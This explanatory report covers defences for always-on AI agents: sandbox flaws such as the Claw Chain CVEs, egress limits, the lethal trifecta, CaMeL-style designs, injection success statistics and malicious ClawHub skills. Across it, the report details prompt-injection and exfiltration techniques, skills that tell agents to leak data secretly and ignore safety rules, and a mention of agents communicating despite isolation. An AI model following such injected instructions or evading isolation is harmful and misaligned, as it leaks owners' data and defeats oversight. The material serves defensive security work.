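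Newer versions of OpenClaw let the operator of a shared gateway require a sandbox for everyone with a particular role. Elevated mode cannot bypass this requirement, and administrators cannot exempt individual sessions from it. If the sandbox is unavailable, the commands fail. This is better than relying on each administrator to remember which chats are safe, though the operator has to turn it on.

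### CVE-2026-24763 and Claw Chain

Sandboxes also fail because of mistakes in their code. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mc68-q9jw-2h3v* (2026) attributes one such flaw, CVE-2026-24763, to unsafe handling of PATH when OpenClaw built commands for its Docker sandbox. PATH is an environment variable that lists the folders where a system looks for programs. A logged-in user who could control environment variables could make unintended commands run inside the container. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 and added tests to keep it from returning.

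MITRE's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026), the official record of the flaw, also places its effect inside the container, so it was not an escape to the host. An intruder could still read the container's files and environment variables, so the harm depended on what the operator had mounted or passed in.

Cyera's *Claw Chain* (15 May 2026) describes four flaws that could give an intruder further access. Cyera, a data security company, reported them to OpenClaw's developers in April. The attack starts with hostile code already running inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, which OpenClaw can use instead of Docker. A malicious plugin or a prompt injection could put that code there.

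CVE-2026-44112 and CVE-2026-44113 let an intruder make OpenClaw read or write files outside its permitted folder. OpenClaw checked that a path led to the folder and then opened the file in a separate step. Between those steps, the intruder could replace part of the path with a symbolic link, which redirects a program to another location. Reading files this way could expose credentials, and writing them could change the configuration or plant a program that remained after the session ended.

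OpenClaw's developers fixed file reading by having the program open the file first and then check the file it had opened, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026). Swapping the file after it is opened then has no effect. For writing, the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) describes a fix that checks the real destination, refuses to follow unsafe links, and uses write functions that work only inside the permitted folder.

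The faulty code was in OpenClaw's file bridge, which moves files between the host and OpenShell. The bridge needs access to the host's files, so an intruder who can misdirect it does not have to break the sandbox to reach them.

OpenClaw's developers had already fixed two similar mistakes in March. One affected saved files, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* (2026), and the other affected reads from remote sandboxes, according to Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg*. The repeated mistakes fit the earlier finding by Suwansathit and colleagues that OpenClaw's developers wrote a separate check for each route through the code.

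CVE-2026-44115 came from a mismatch between OpenClaw's command checker and the shell, the same problem that had undermined its lists of permitted commands. A permitted command could contain a block of text that the shell would fill in, after the check, with the values of environment variables, including keys. The developers changed the checker to reject such blocks, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026).

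CVE-2026-44118, a flaw in OpenClaw, let a program on the gateway's machine pose as the owner. The program needed a valid token, but OpenClaw trusted the program's own claim about who was making the request. The program could then change the gateway's configuration or add scheduled jobs. According to Corgea's copy of the project's advisory, the fixed version issues different tokens to owners and other callers, and uses only the token to decide who is the owner.

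Version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws. Cyera also advised operators to replace every credential that OpenClaw could reach, since an update does not cancel a key that someone has already copied.

Cyera rated the severity of the file-writing flaw 9.6 out of 10, while the GitHub Advisory Database rates it 5.3 and 6.0 under two versions of the scoring system. The database lists the attack as difficult and includes only unwanted changes to files, not disclosure, in its scores.

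Cyera cites two scans that found about 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers on the public internet. Far fewer were probably vulnerable to the whole chain, because the file flaws affected only installations that used OpenShell, which operators have to choose. Operators without any sandbox were no safer, since their agents' commands could already read and write the same files.

### Limiting where data can go

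Egress control limits which outside addresses a program can send data to. By default, OpenClaw's Docker sandbox has no network connection, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*. Commands in it cannot download software, and the sandboxed browser needs a separate network to work. The default does not restrict the gateway's own connections, so an agent with a messaging tool can still send a secret to someone in a chat.

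Stronger control has to cover the whole agent. For example, an agent that answers a small firm's mail and receives its instructions by email needs to reach only the mail provider and the model provider. The operator can run it in a virtual machine whose only network connection is to a proxy on the host, a program that forwards requests only to those two providers. The agent cannot edit the proxy's list of allowed addresses because the list is stored outside the virtual machine.

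The virtual machine's lack of a route to the internet matters as much as the list. Anthropic notes that some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, and those connections fail in this virtual machine.

A hostile email now tries to get the agent to disclose the firm's mailbox.

| What the agent tries to do | Result with the address list | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
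| Upload the mailbox to a stranger's website | Blocked | Nothing else needed |
| Email the mailbox to a stranger | Allowed | A read-only token or a list of permitted recipients |
| Save it in a stranger's account at the mail or model provider | Allowed, if the agent has a login for that account | A proxy that replaces the agent's credentials with the firm's own |

Data can leave through a permitted service because a network address identifies the company running the service, not the recipient or account. For example, the firm using the agent and an outsider may have accounts with the same mail provider, so an agent allowed to reach that provider could send the firm's data to the outsider.

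A simple proxy may be unable to verify which site a program is contacting. Anthropic warns that its sandbox's proxy normally relies on the site name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. On some shared hosting systems, a program can name a permitted site while sending the encrypted request to another. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check that the two sites match and can also act as a credential broker, but the operator then has to install and protect its certificates.

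The list is still worth having. It stops hostile code from downloading more tools or taking orders directly from an intruder's server.

### Agents designed around isolation

NanoClaw runs each active session in its own container, using Docker by default, and deletes the container afterwards. The agent can read its settings but not change them. An operator who wants to mount extra folders has to list them in a file that no container can access. Keys stay with a credential broker on the host, and the session does not start if the broker is unavailable.

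This division keeps the agent's commands away from both the host's files and the keys better than either of OpenClaw's arrangements does. The host process is still trusted, however, so a serious flaw in it could expose everything.

By default, a NanoClaw container can reach the internet directly. NanoClaw has a network block that prevents this, but the developers leave it off because it breaks programs that do not use the proxy. If an operator turns it on, NanoClaw will not start an agent unless the block is in place.

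NanoClaw acknowledges that a manipulated agent can still send messages to any chat it already serves, delete its group's shared files, and make purchases or other requests with the credentials it is allowed to use. The agent can also write hostile instructions into its memory, which remains after NanoClaw deletes the container.

Cloudflare's Moltworker, a proof of concept from January 2026, moves OpenClaw to a container on Cloudflare's servers, which protects the owner's home computer. But the gateway and the agent's commands run in the same container, so a manipulated agent may be able to reach secrets that the gateway holds there.

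NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an agent inside OpenShell, with separate limits on network connections, files and processes. An operator can change the network rules or approve a blocked connection while the agent is running. NVIDIA says that changing the main file and process limits requires a new sandbox. This suits an always-on agent, which may need to reach a new address at short notice but should rarely need access to new folders. However, a careless approval can open the network during a run.

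Windows offers several levels of containment under one set of rules. Microsoft recommends process isolation for code that has to run quickly, such as the output of a coding agent. A separate session also keeps the agent away from the owner's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse, which could prevent it from approving its own requests. As of June 2026, small virtual machines and Linux containers were planned but not yet available.

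Microsoft reports that OpenClaw's gateway can run inside the Windows system, and that NVIDIA is bringing OpenShell to the same system. An operator may therefore depend on three companies' code for one sandbox, and Claw Chain showed how a mistake in the connecting code can expose the host.

The accounts of all four designs come from the companies and developers who built them, so they describe intended protection rather than test results. The independent findings here concern OpenClaw. Cyera's researchers tested its connection to OpenShell, and Averlon credits outside researchers with the March discovery about remote sandboxes. The Claw Chain file flaws were in OpenClaw's code, so they provide little evidence of how well OpenShell would resist a direct attack.

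Another reason for stronger barriers, according to Microsoft, is that research suggests language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated.

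## Handling content the agent cannot trust

The small firm's mail agent in the network example can contact only two companies, but it opens every email that arrives. Any of those emails could contain a prompt injection. If the model follows it, the agent can misuse the mailbox through connections the firm deliberately allowed.

An allowlist of senders does not stop hostile instructions from reaching the agent, because the owner may ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and strangers wrote most of it. Wang and colleagues point out that web pages, retrieved documents and the output of other tools can also carry such instructions.

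The model receives all this text together with the owner's request. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), the model cannot reliably rank instructions by their source.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside content and labels its source. It also deletes strings that some self-hosted models use to separate one speaker's turn from the next, since an email with a forged separator could pass for a message from the operator. Deleting these strings stops the forgery, but the model can still follow a request inside the markers.

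### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

If an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out, an attacker can trick it into sending them that private data. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the third the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests, though an injection can still distort ChatGPT's answer.

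It is hard to find every way an agent can leak data. Anthropic had restricted the tool Claude uses to open web pages, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site on which Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such a message, it could load images from outside websites, and those requests could carry data to an attacker.

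Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Suppose the small firm is a plumbing business. Its agent reads customers' emails, looks up past jobs and sends replies, so it has all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. Meta offers three remedies for a similar agent. The first is to read mail only from trusted senders, but the firm's new customers are strangers. The second is to work without real data, but then the agent could not look up past jobs. The third, the only practical one for the firm, is to write only to trusted recipients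 unless a person has checked the draft.

The two rules cover different harms.

| What a hostile email makes the agent do | Does the trifecta cover it? | Does the Rule of Two cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the mailbox to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a customer's complaint | No, because nothing leaves the mailbox | Yes, because deletion changes something |
| Ask a colleague to approve a payment | No, because it requires no private data | Not if the agent can write freely to trusted recipients |
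| Leave an urgent email out of a summary | No | No |

An attack can do serious harm without sending anything out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which an agent checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A hostile email is designed to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user misses the deadline and sees nothing wrong.

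The third row describes a weakness in Meta's remedy. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns against treating email to colleagues as safe, because an attacker could use it to get a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert.

Meta excludes ordinary agent mistakes and misleading answers from its rule. The rule applies to one session at a time, so it can miss an instruction that the agent saves to memory and reads later. Meta acknowledges that background processes are hard to fit into the rule because human approval may disrupt them or not work, which is a serious limitation for always-on agents.

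### A reader agent without tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

OpenClaw's developers recommend a simple arrangement called a reader agent. Suppose a customer emails the plumbing firm to ask for an appointment.

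1. Ordinary code fetches the email and gives it to the reader, which has no tools.
2. The reader writes a summary. A hostile email may manipulate the reader, but the reader cannot send or delete anything.
3. The main agent receives the summary, checks the calendar and replies to the customer.

The weakness is in the third step, where the main agent's model reads the summary just as it would have read the email. A manipulated reader could write that the owner wants copies of recent invoices sent to a new address. Even a reader that works correctly may pass the request on, since an accurate summary includes any requests in the email.

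A typed field can carry much less than a 200-word summary, which can express almost any instruction. The firm could have the reader return only a date and one of three kinds of job, and have ordinary code reject anything else. If the firm takes bookings up to 60 days ahead, the reader has 180 possible answers. A hostile email can make it choose the wrong one and waste a plumber's morning, but none of the answers can contain a request for invoices.

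The protection disappears if the form includes a field for notes. A customer's name is also free text, so ordinary code should copy it into the reply without showing it to the main model.

The same idea works for large sets of documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds the month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to label it an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

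Typed fields lose detail. If a customer writes that water is coming through the ceiling, a date and a job type may not convey the urgency. The firm could add a yes-or-no field for emergencies and have a person read any email marked "yes".

### A plan made before reading

Another design lets the agent read more freely but fixes its actions in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss.

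1. The model sees only the request and writes a plan with two tool calls: read today's calendar, then email the boss at a stated address.
2. The software locks the plan.
3. The assistant reads the calendar, which may include an invitation from an attacker.
4. The assistant writes the email and sends it to the address in the plan.

The invitation cannot add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. If the recipient is the attacker, as when the plumbing firm answers a hostile enquiry, a manipulated reply could include confidential details.

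Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness under this design, because its sequence of actions rarely has to depend on what strangers wrote. However, the assistant can't carry out requests such as "do whatever this email asks".

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it cannot know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan with branches for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for agents that work through ordinary tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

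An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices.

### Separate models for planning and reading

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model that can request tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted text but has no tools.

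Suppose the plumbing firm's owner asks the agent to find the address in this morning's enquiry and send it to Dana, one of the plumbers. The privileged model requests the email, and ordinary software stores it under a label such as "email 1". The quarantined model extracts the address, which the software stores as "address 1". The privileged model then requests a message to Dana containing "address 1", and the software fills in the real text as it sends the message, so the privileged model never reads the address.

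A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return something other than an address, and Dana would receive it. The two-model design keeps hostile text away from the model that chooses actions, but it does not check whether the data is correct or suitable for the recipient.

### How CaMeL tracks data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) added such a check in a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that uses formal logic to check plans, describes how CaMeL works. CaMeL would handle the message to Dana in the following steps.

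1. **Program.** The privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the result to Dana.
2. **Labels.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and records that its text came from an outside sender.
3. **Extraction.** The quarantined model returns the address. The interpreter gives it the same label as the email, because it came from the email.
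4. **Policy.** Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's rules. Dana's name came from the owner's request, and the rules allow customers' addresses to go to plumbers.
5. **Action.** The interpreter sends the message.

If the owner had instead asked the agent to send an old invoice to whatever address the email gave, CaMeL would label that address as coming from an outsider. A policy could then block the message or ask the owner whether to send it. The decision depends on where the address came from, so CaMeL does not have to detect whether the email is hostile.

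Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with nine attacks on each task. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which rehearses its plan on made-up data before using it on the real account. These are the results with GPT-5.2.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
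|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 1 of 240 completed runs |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 completed runs |
| Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 runs |

The completion figures are rough, with margins of about 19 to 27 percentage points, because there were only 16 different tasks. Turning on the policies still lowered completion substantially, and it stopped only one more attack, partly because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed an action that a sensible plan would never include. Planning before reading is usually enough to stop those attacks, so the test provides little evidence about what policies would add against attacks that use actions already in the plan.

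Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori lets a plan mark specific untrusted data as acceptable, and the plan for this task did so. Without that option, Randori blocked the attack but also could not pay a genuine bill, because a record of where data came from is not enough to tell whether a bill is real.

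CaMeL's protection also depends on correct code. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make CaMeL treat the result as trusted. They proved mathematically that their own interpreter is free of this kind of flaw. This guarantee holds only if someone labels the data sources correctly and puts checks on the sensitive tools.

### When one agent instructs another

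Even CaMeL can fail when one agent passes a summary to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off. One could read a database, one could send messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The researchers hid an instruction in the database, then asked the coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants.

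The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as its user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator can tell the messaging agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and the content is passed as a stored value that the messaging agent's planning model never reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. An operator who uses a reader agent needs the same separation.

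Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models in three setups, using a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
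| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. Every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another as text, a route that multi-CaMeL blocks. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL may reflect limited ability more than resistance to attacks, since it completed only about 28% of ordinary tasks.

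On a separate set of 112 workplace tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. These figures exclude any further loss from policies, which the researchers left off throughout.

### How often injections succeed

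GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable without CaMeL, despite its 0% result. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that their benchmark may lack stronger attacks, and that in large tests where people adapted their attacks, they broke every leading model tested.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a test of this kind as a public competition, held by the security company Gray Swan with leading AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

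Participants found at least one working attack even against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

Newer models did better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten runs of each. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions.

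On 26 August 2026, weeks after Anthropic published that result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second attack worked in three of five and four of five. The agent had only been asked to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

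Five runs show that the attack worked, but they are too few to estimate its success rate. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of scenarios, while Rehberger looked for a weakness in one product.

An always-on agent gives attackers many chances to succeed. If they send it 300 hostile emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

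| Success rate per attempt | Chance that at least one of 300 succeeds | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 693 |

A perfect test score doesn't prove that an agent will resist every attack. If 720 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 300 attacks succeeds is about 71%. The Trajectory Labs runs were repeats of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attacks.

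Real attempts are not independent either. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. A low average success rate can therefore combine many texts that never work, even if sent 300 times, with a few that usually work the first time.

Attacks were also easier in the competition than they usually are, because attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often real agents fail.

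### Better models or stricter designs

Better models protect an agent without restricting what it can do, and models are improving. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the competition's successful attacks on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the multi-agent test, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so CaMeL would have prevented none, and it would have made the agent complete fewer tasks.

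Models and filters can also catch attacks that data tracking cannot. The false bill that fooled Randori came from the file the user had named, so only a judgement about its contents could have stopped the payment. Catching an email written to keep a deadline out of a summary also requires judging its contents.

But a filter that catches most attacks gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Willison calls catching 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Models from different companies also share weaknesses. In the competition, one attack template worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

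Limits built into an agent's design do not weaken with repeated attacks. If the component that reads email can return only a date and a job type, hostile emails can influence only those two values, however many the attacker sends. Such limits therefore protect against theft and destruction better than a strong model does, provided that the code enforcing them is correct. A strong model is still worth using for the harms that remain, such as misleading summaries.

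Operators cannot easily add CaMeL to an agent they have assembled from ready-made tools. Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether. The plumbing firm can come close to this with two agents. The first handles bookings through typed fields, sends replies from a fixed template and cannot access old mail. The second can search old mail and draft answers to everything else, but it has no tool for sending mail, deleting mail or opening web pages. The owner reads each draft as plain text before sending it.

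## Vetting skills and plugins

Emails and web pages reach the model marked as outside content, but an installed skill has the same authority as the operator's own instructions, even if a stranger wrote it. The operator therefore has to vet a skill before installing it.

### How skills and plugins differ from packages

Unlike an ordinary software package, a skill consists mainly of instructions for the model. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that a skill can therefore carry a prompt injection as well as harmful code, and that it uses whatever permissions the session already has. A reviewer who checks only the code could approve a skill whose text tells the agent to send private files to a stranger.

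Most skills have no code to check. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Only about 20% came with any files besides the instructions, and about 10% included code.

Plugins run inside the gateway, and GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) confirms that OpenClaw treats their code as trusted. Plugins need stricter review than skills because a malicious plugin can read the gateway's secrets or change its settings without involving the model.

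### The ClawHub audit

In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked every skill then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what appeared to be a single campaign.

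These skills posed as tools people wanted, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube video summarisers. Another 29 had names resembling "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional, but according to its "Prerequisites" section, the skill would not work until users installed a helper program.

The helper was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, documents, and the keys used to log in to other computers. The Windows version could also record what the user typed.

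Of the other six skills, two offered a working search tool with a backdoor hidden deep in the code, and three prompted users to install a fake login tool. The last was disguised as a weather service and sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address.

Suwansathit and colleagues studied a similar skill that promised stock market data. The agent read the skill's instructions and told the owner to install a helper program. The owner ran the installation command in an ordinary terminal window. OpenClaw's command rules apply only to commands that the agent requests, so they never checked this one. A sandbox around the agent's tools would not have contained it either.

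### Why later counts differ

Later figures range from less than 1% to more than 40%, mainly because they measure different things. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early estimate by Bitdefender. *Context Matters* (2026) counted the skills that ClawHub's own scanner flagged, while Koc and colleagues used the final verdicts of ClawHub's automated review.

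| Date in 2026 | Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | Skills judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Early February | Bitdefender | Analysed skills with malicious content | About 17% |
| 16 February | Koi | Skills judged malicious | 824 of over 10,700 (about 8%) |
| March | *Context Matters* | Skills the scanner flagged as suspicious | 5,973 of 14,244 (42%) |
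| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | "Malicious" verdicts | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | "Suspicious" verdicts | 25,504 of 67,453 (38%) |

Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled within weeks, while their share of the registry fell. The drop to 0.3% by the end of May is harder to interpret, because ClawHub had removed or labelled the skills from the first campaigns and nobody had manually checked the automated verdicts for the whole registry. Koc and colleagues do not present their figures as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. A "suspicious" verdict may only mean that a legitimate skill has a lot of power.

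### Cisco's test of a popular skill

Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, tested a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?". Cisco's Skill Scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill contained instructions for the agent to secretly send data to a server that the skill's author controlled. It also contained text meant to make the model ignore its safety rules and run the command without asking.

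The three researchers called the skill "functionally malware", but they do not report what data it sent, and the skill author's motive is unclear. Somebody had also inflated the skill's ranking to first place in the registry, so a user who chose skills by popularity would have found it first.

### A vetting procedure

An operator can vet a skill or plugin in the following order, stopping at the first step that gives a reason to reject it.

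1. **Need.** The operator checks whether the agent's existing tools, with a few sentences of the operator's own instructions, could do the job. This step misses hostile skills that are also useful, such as the two with a working search tool.

2. **Publisher.** The operator checks the exact spelling of the name, what else the publisher has released and whether the source code is public. Ratings rarely help. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78% of the skills on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment. Checking the publisher also misses an honest publisher whose account a thief has taken over.

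3. **Requested access.** The operator compares the accounts, keys and commands that the skill requests with what its task requires. This misses access that the skill does not declare. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 skills for signs of twelve powerful abilities, such as running commands or reading credentials. Of about 154,000 matches, only 450 came from a formal declaration.

4. **Instructions and code.** The operator reads every file, looking especially for helper programs, unreadable commands and links to instructions elsewhere. This misses anything the skill downloads later. Unit 42 found a financial advice skill that fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change them after installation.

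5. **Pinned version.** The operator installs one exact version and keeps a hash of its files, so that any later change is detectable. Pinning a version that was malicious from the start only preserves it.

6. **Trial in isolation.** The operator runs the skill in a sandbox with a test account and invented data. Unit 42 recommends comparing the addresses it contacts with its documentation. A trial misses a skill that waits several weeks or acts only when it finds something valuable.

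7. **Updates.** The operator compares each new version with the approved one and repeats the earlier checks on whatever changed. This misses changes on a remote server, which need no update. OpenClaw can also load an edited skill file on the agent's next turn, so the agent and other users should not be able to write to the skill folder.

### What ClawHub does now

ClawHub began scanning all skills in February 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub checked each skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. It approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It repeated the scans daily.

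Scanning did not stop every attack. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the campaign Koi had exposed, and one of those two had passed ClawHub's audit. Another contained a file too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

In late November, anyone could still publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit that uses two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G. ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, takes their findings into account and checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with one another. A skill can receive "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", along with a separate rating of how much power the skill has.

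According to the audit page, a pass is no guarantee. As of November, for example, one of the scanners, A.I.G, could not inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub sensibly rejected any skill that contained them.

According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can also report a skill, and ClawHub can hide it during a review. ClawHub warns publishers who show strong signs of abuse and may automatically act against their accounts if the signs persist.

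### How often the scanners are wrong

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners that ClawHub used in May: VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static analyser. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a "malicious" verdict. SkillSpector, which examines instructions and requested abilities, flagged only 14 of them, but it flagged 75% of the skills with a "suspicious" verdict.

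Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were studying their own employers' tools. Because they used ClawHub's automated verdict as the reference, their comparison shows that the scanners disagreed but not which one was right.

Xiong and Zhang measured the scanners' errors. Two reviewers with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malicious skills.

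| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 61% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry. ClawHub has since added A.I.G, and there appears to be no comparable study of the new combination.

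Operators can also run a scanner themselves. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on 140 skills. It caught 73 of the 80 malicious ones but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With a small language model added, the scanner caught only about 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones.

False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 10 skills in 1,000 are malicious. At the first set of rates, the scanner would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 545 harmless skills, so only about one in 60 flagged skills would be malicious. An operator who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. A scan can still point a reviewer to particular lines, but it cannot replace reading the skill.

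### Signing, install policies and locked dependencies

A digital signature lets the installer confirm that a skill has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. This protects against someone who alters the skill on its way to the user. A valid signature does not show that the skill is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign malware. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend both signing skills and reviewing their content.

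In June, Koc and colleagues wrote that signing had been proposed for ClawHub but not yet implemented. OpenClaw can verify some plugin downloads against a hash that ClawHub publishes. This catches a damaged or altered download, but an intruder who controlled ClawHub could replace both the plugin and the hash. An operator who keeps a separate copy of the hash can detect that replacement.

As of July, OpenClaw did not block dangerous code during installation by default. Operators can set an install policy by supplying their own program, which OpenClaw runs after it downloads a skill or plugin and before it completes the installation. A company could use this to reject everything except versions on an approved list.

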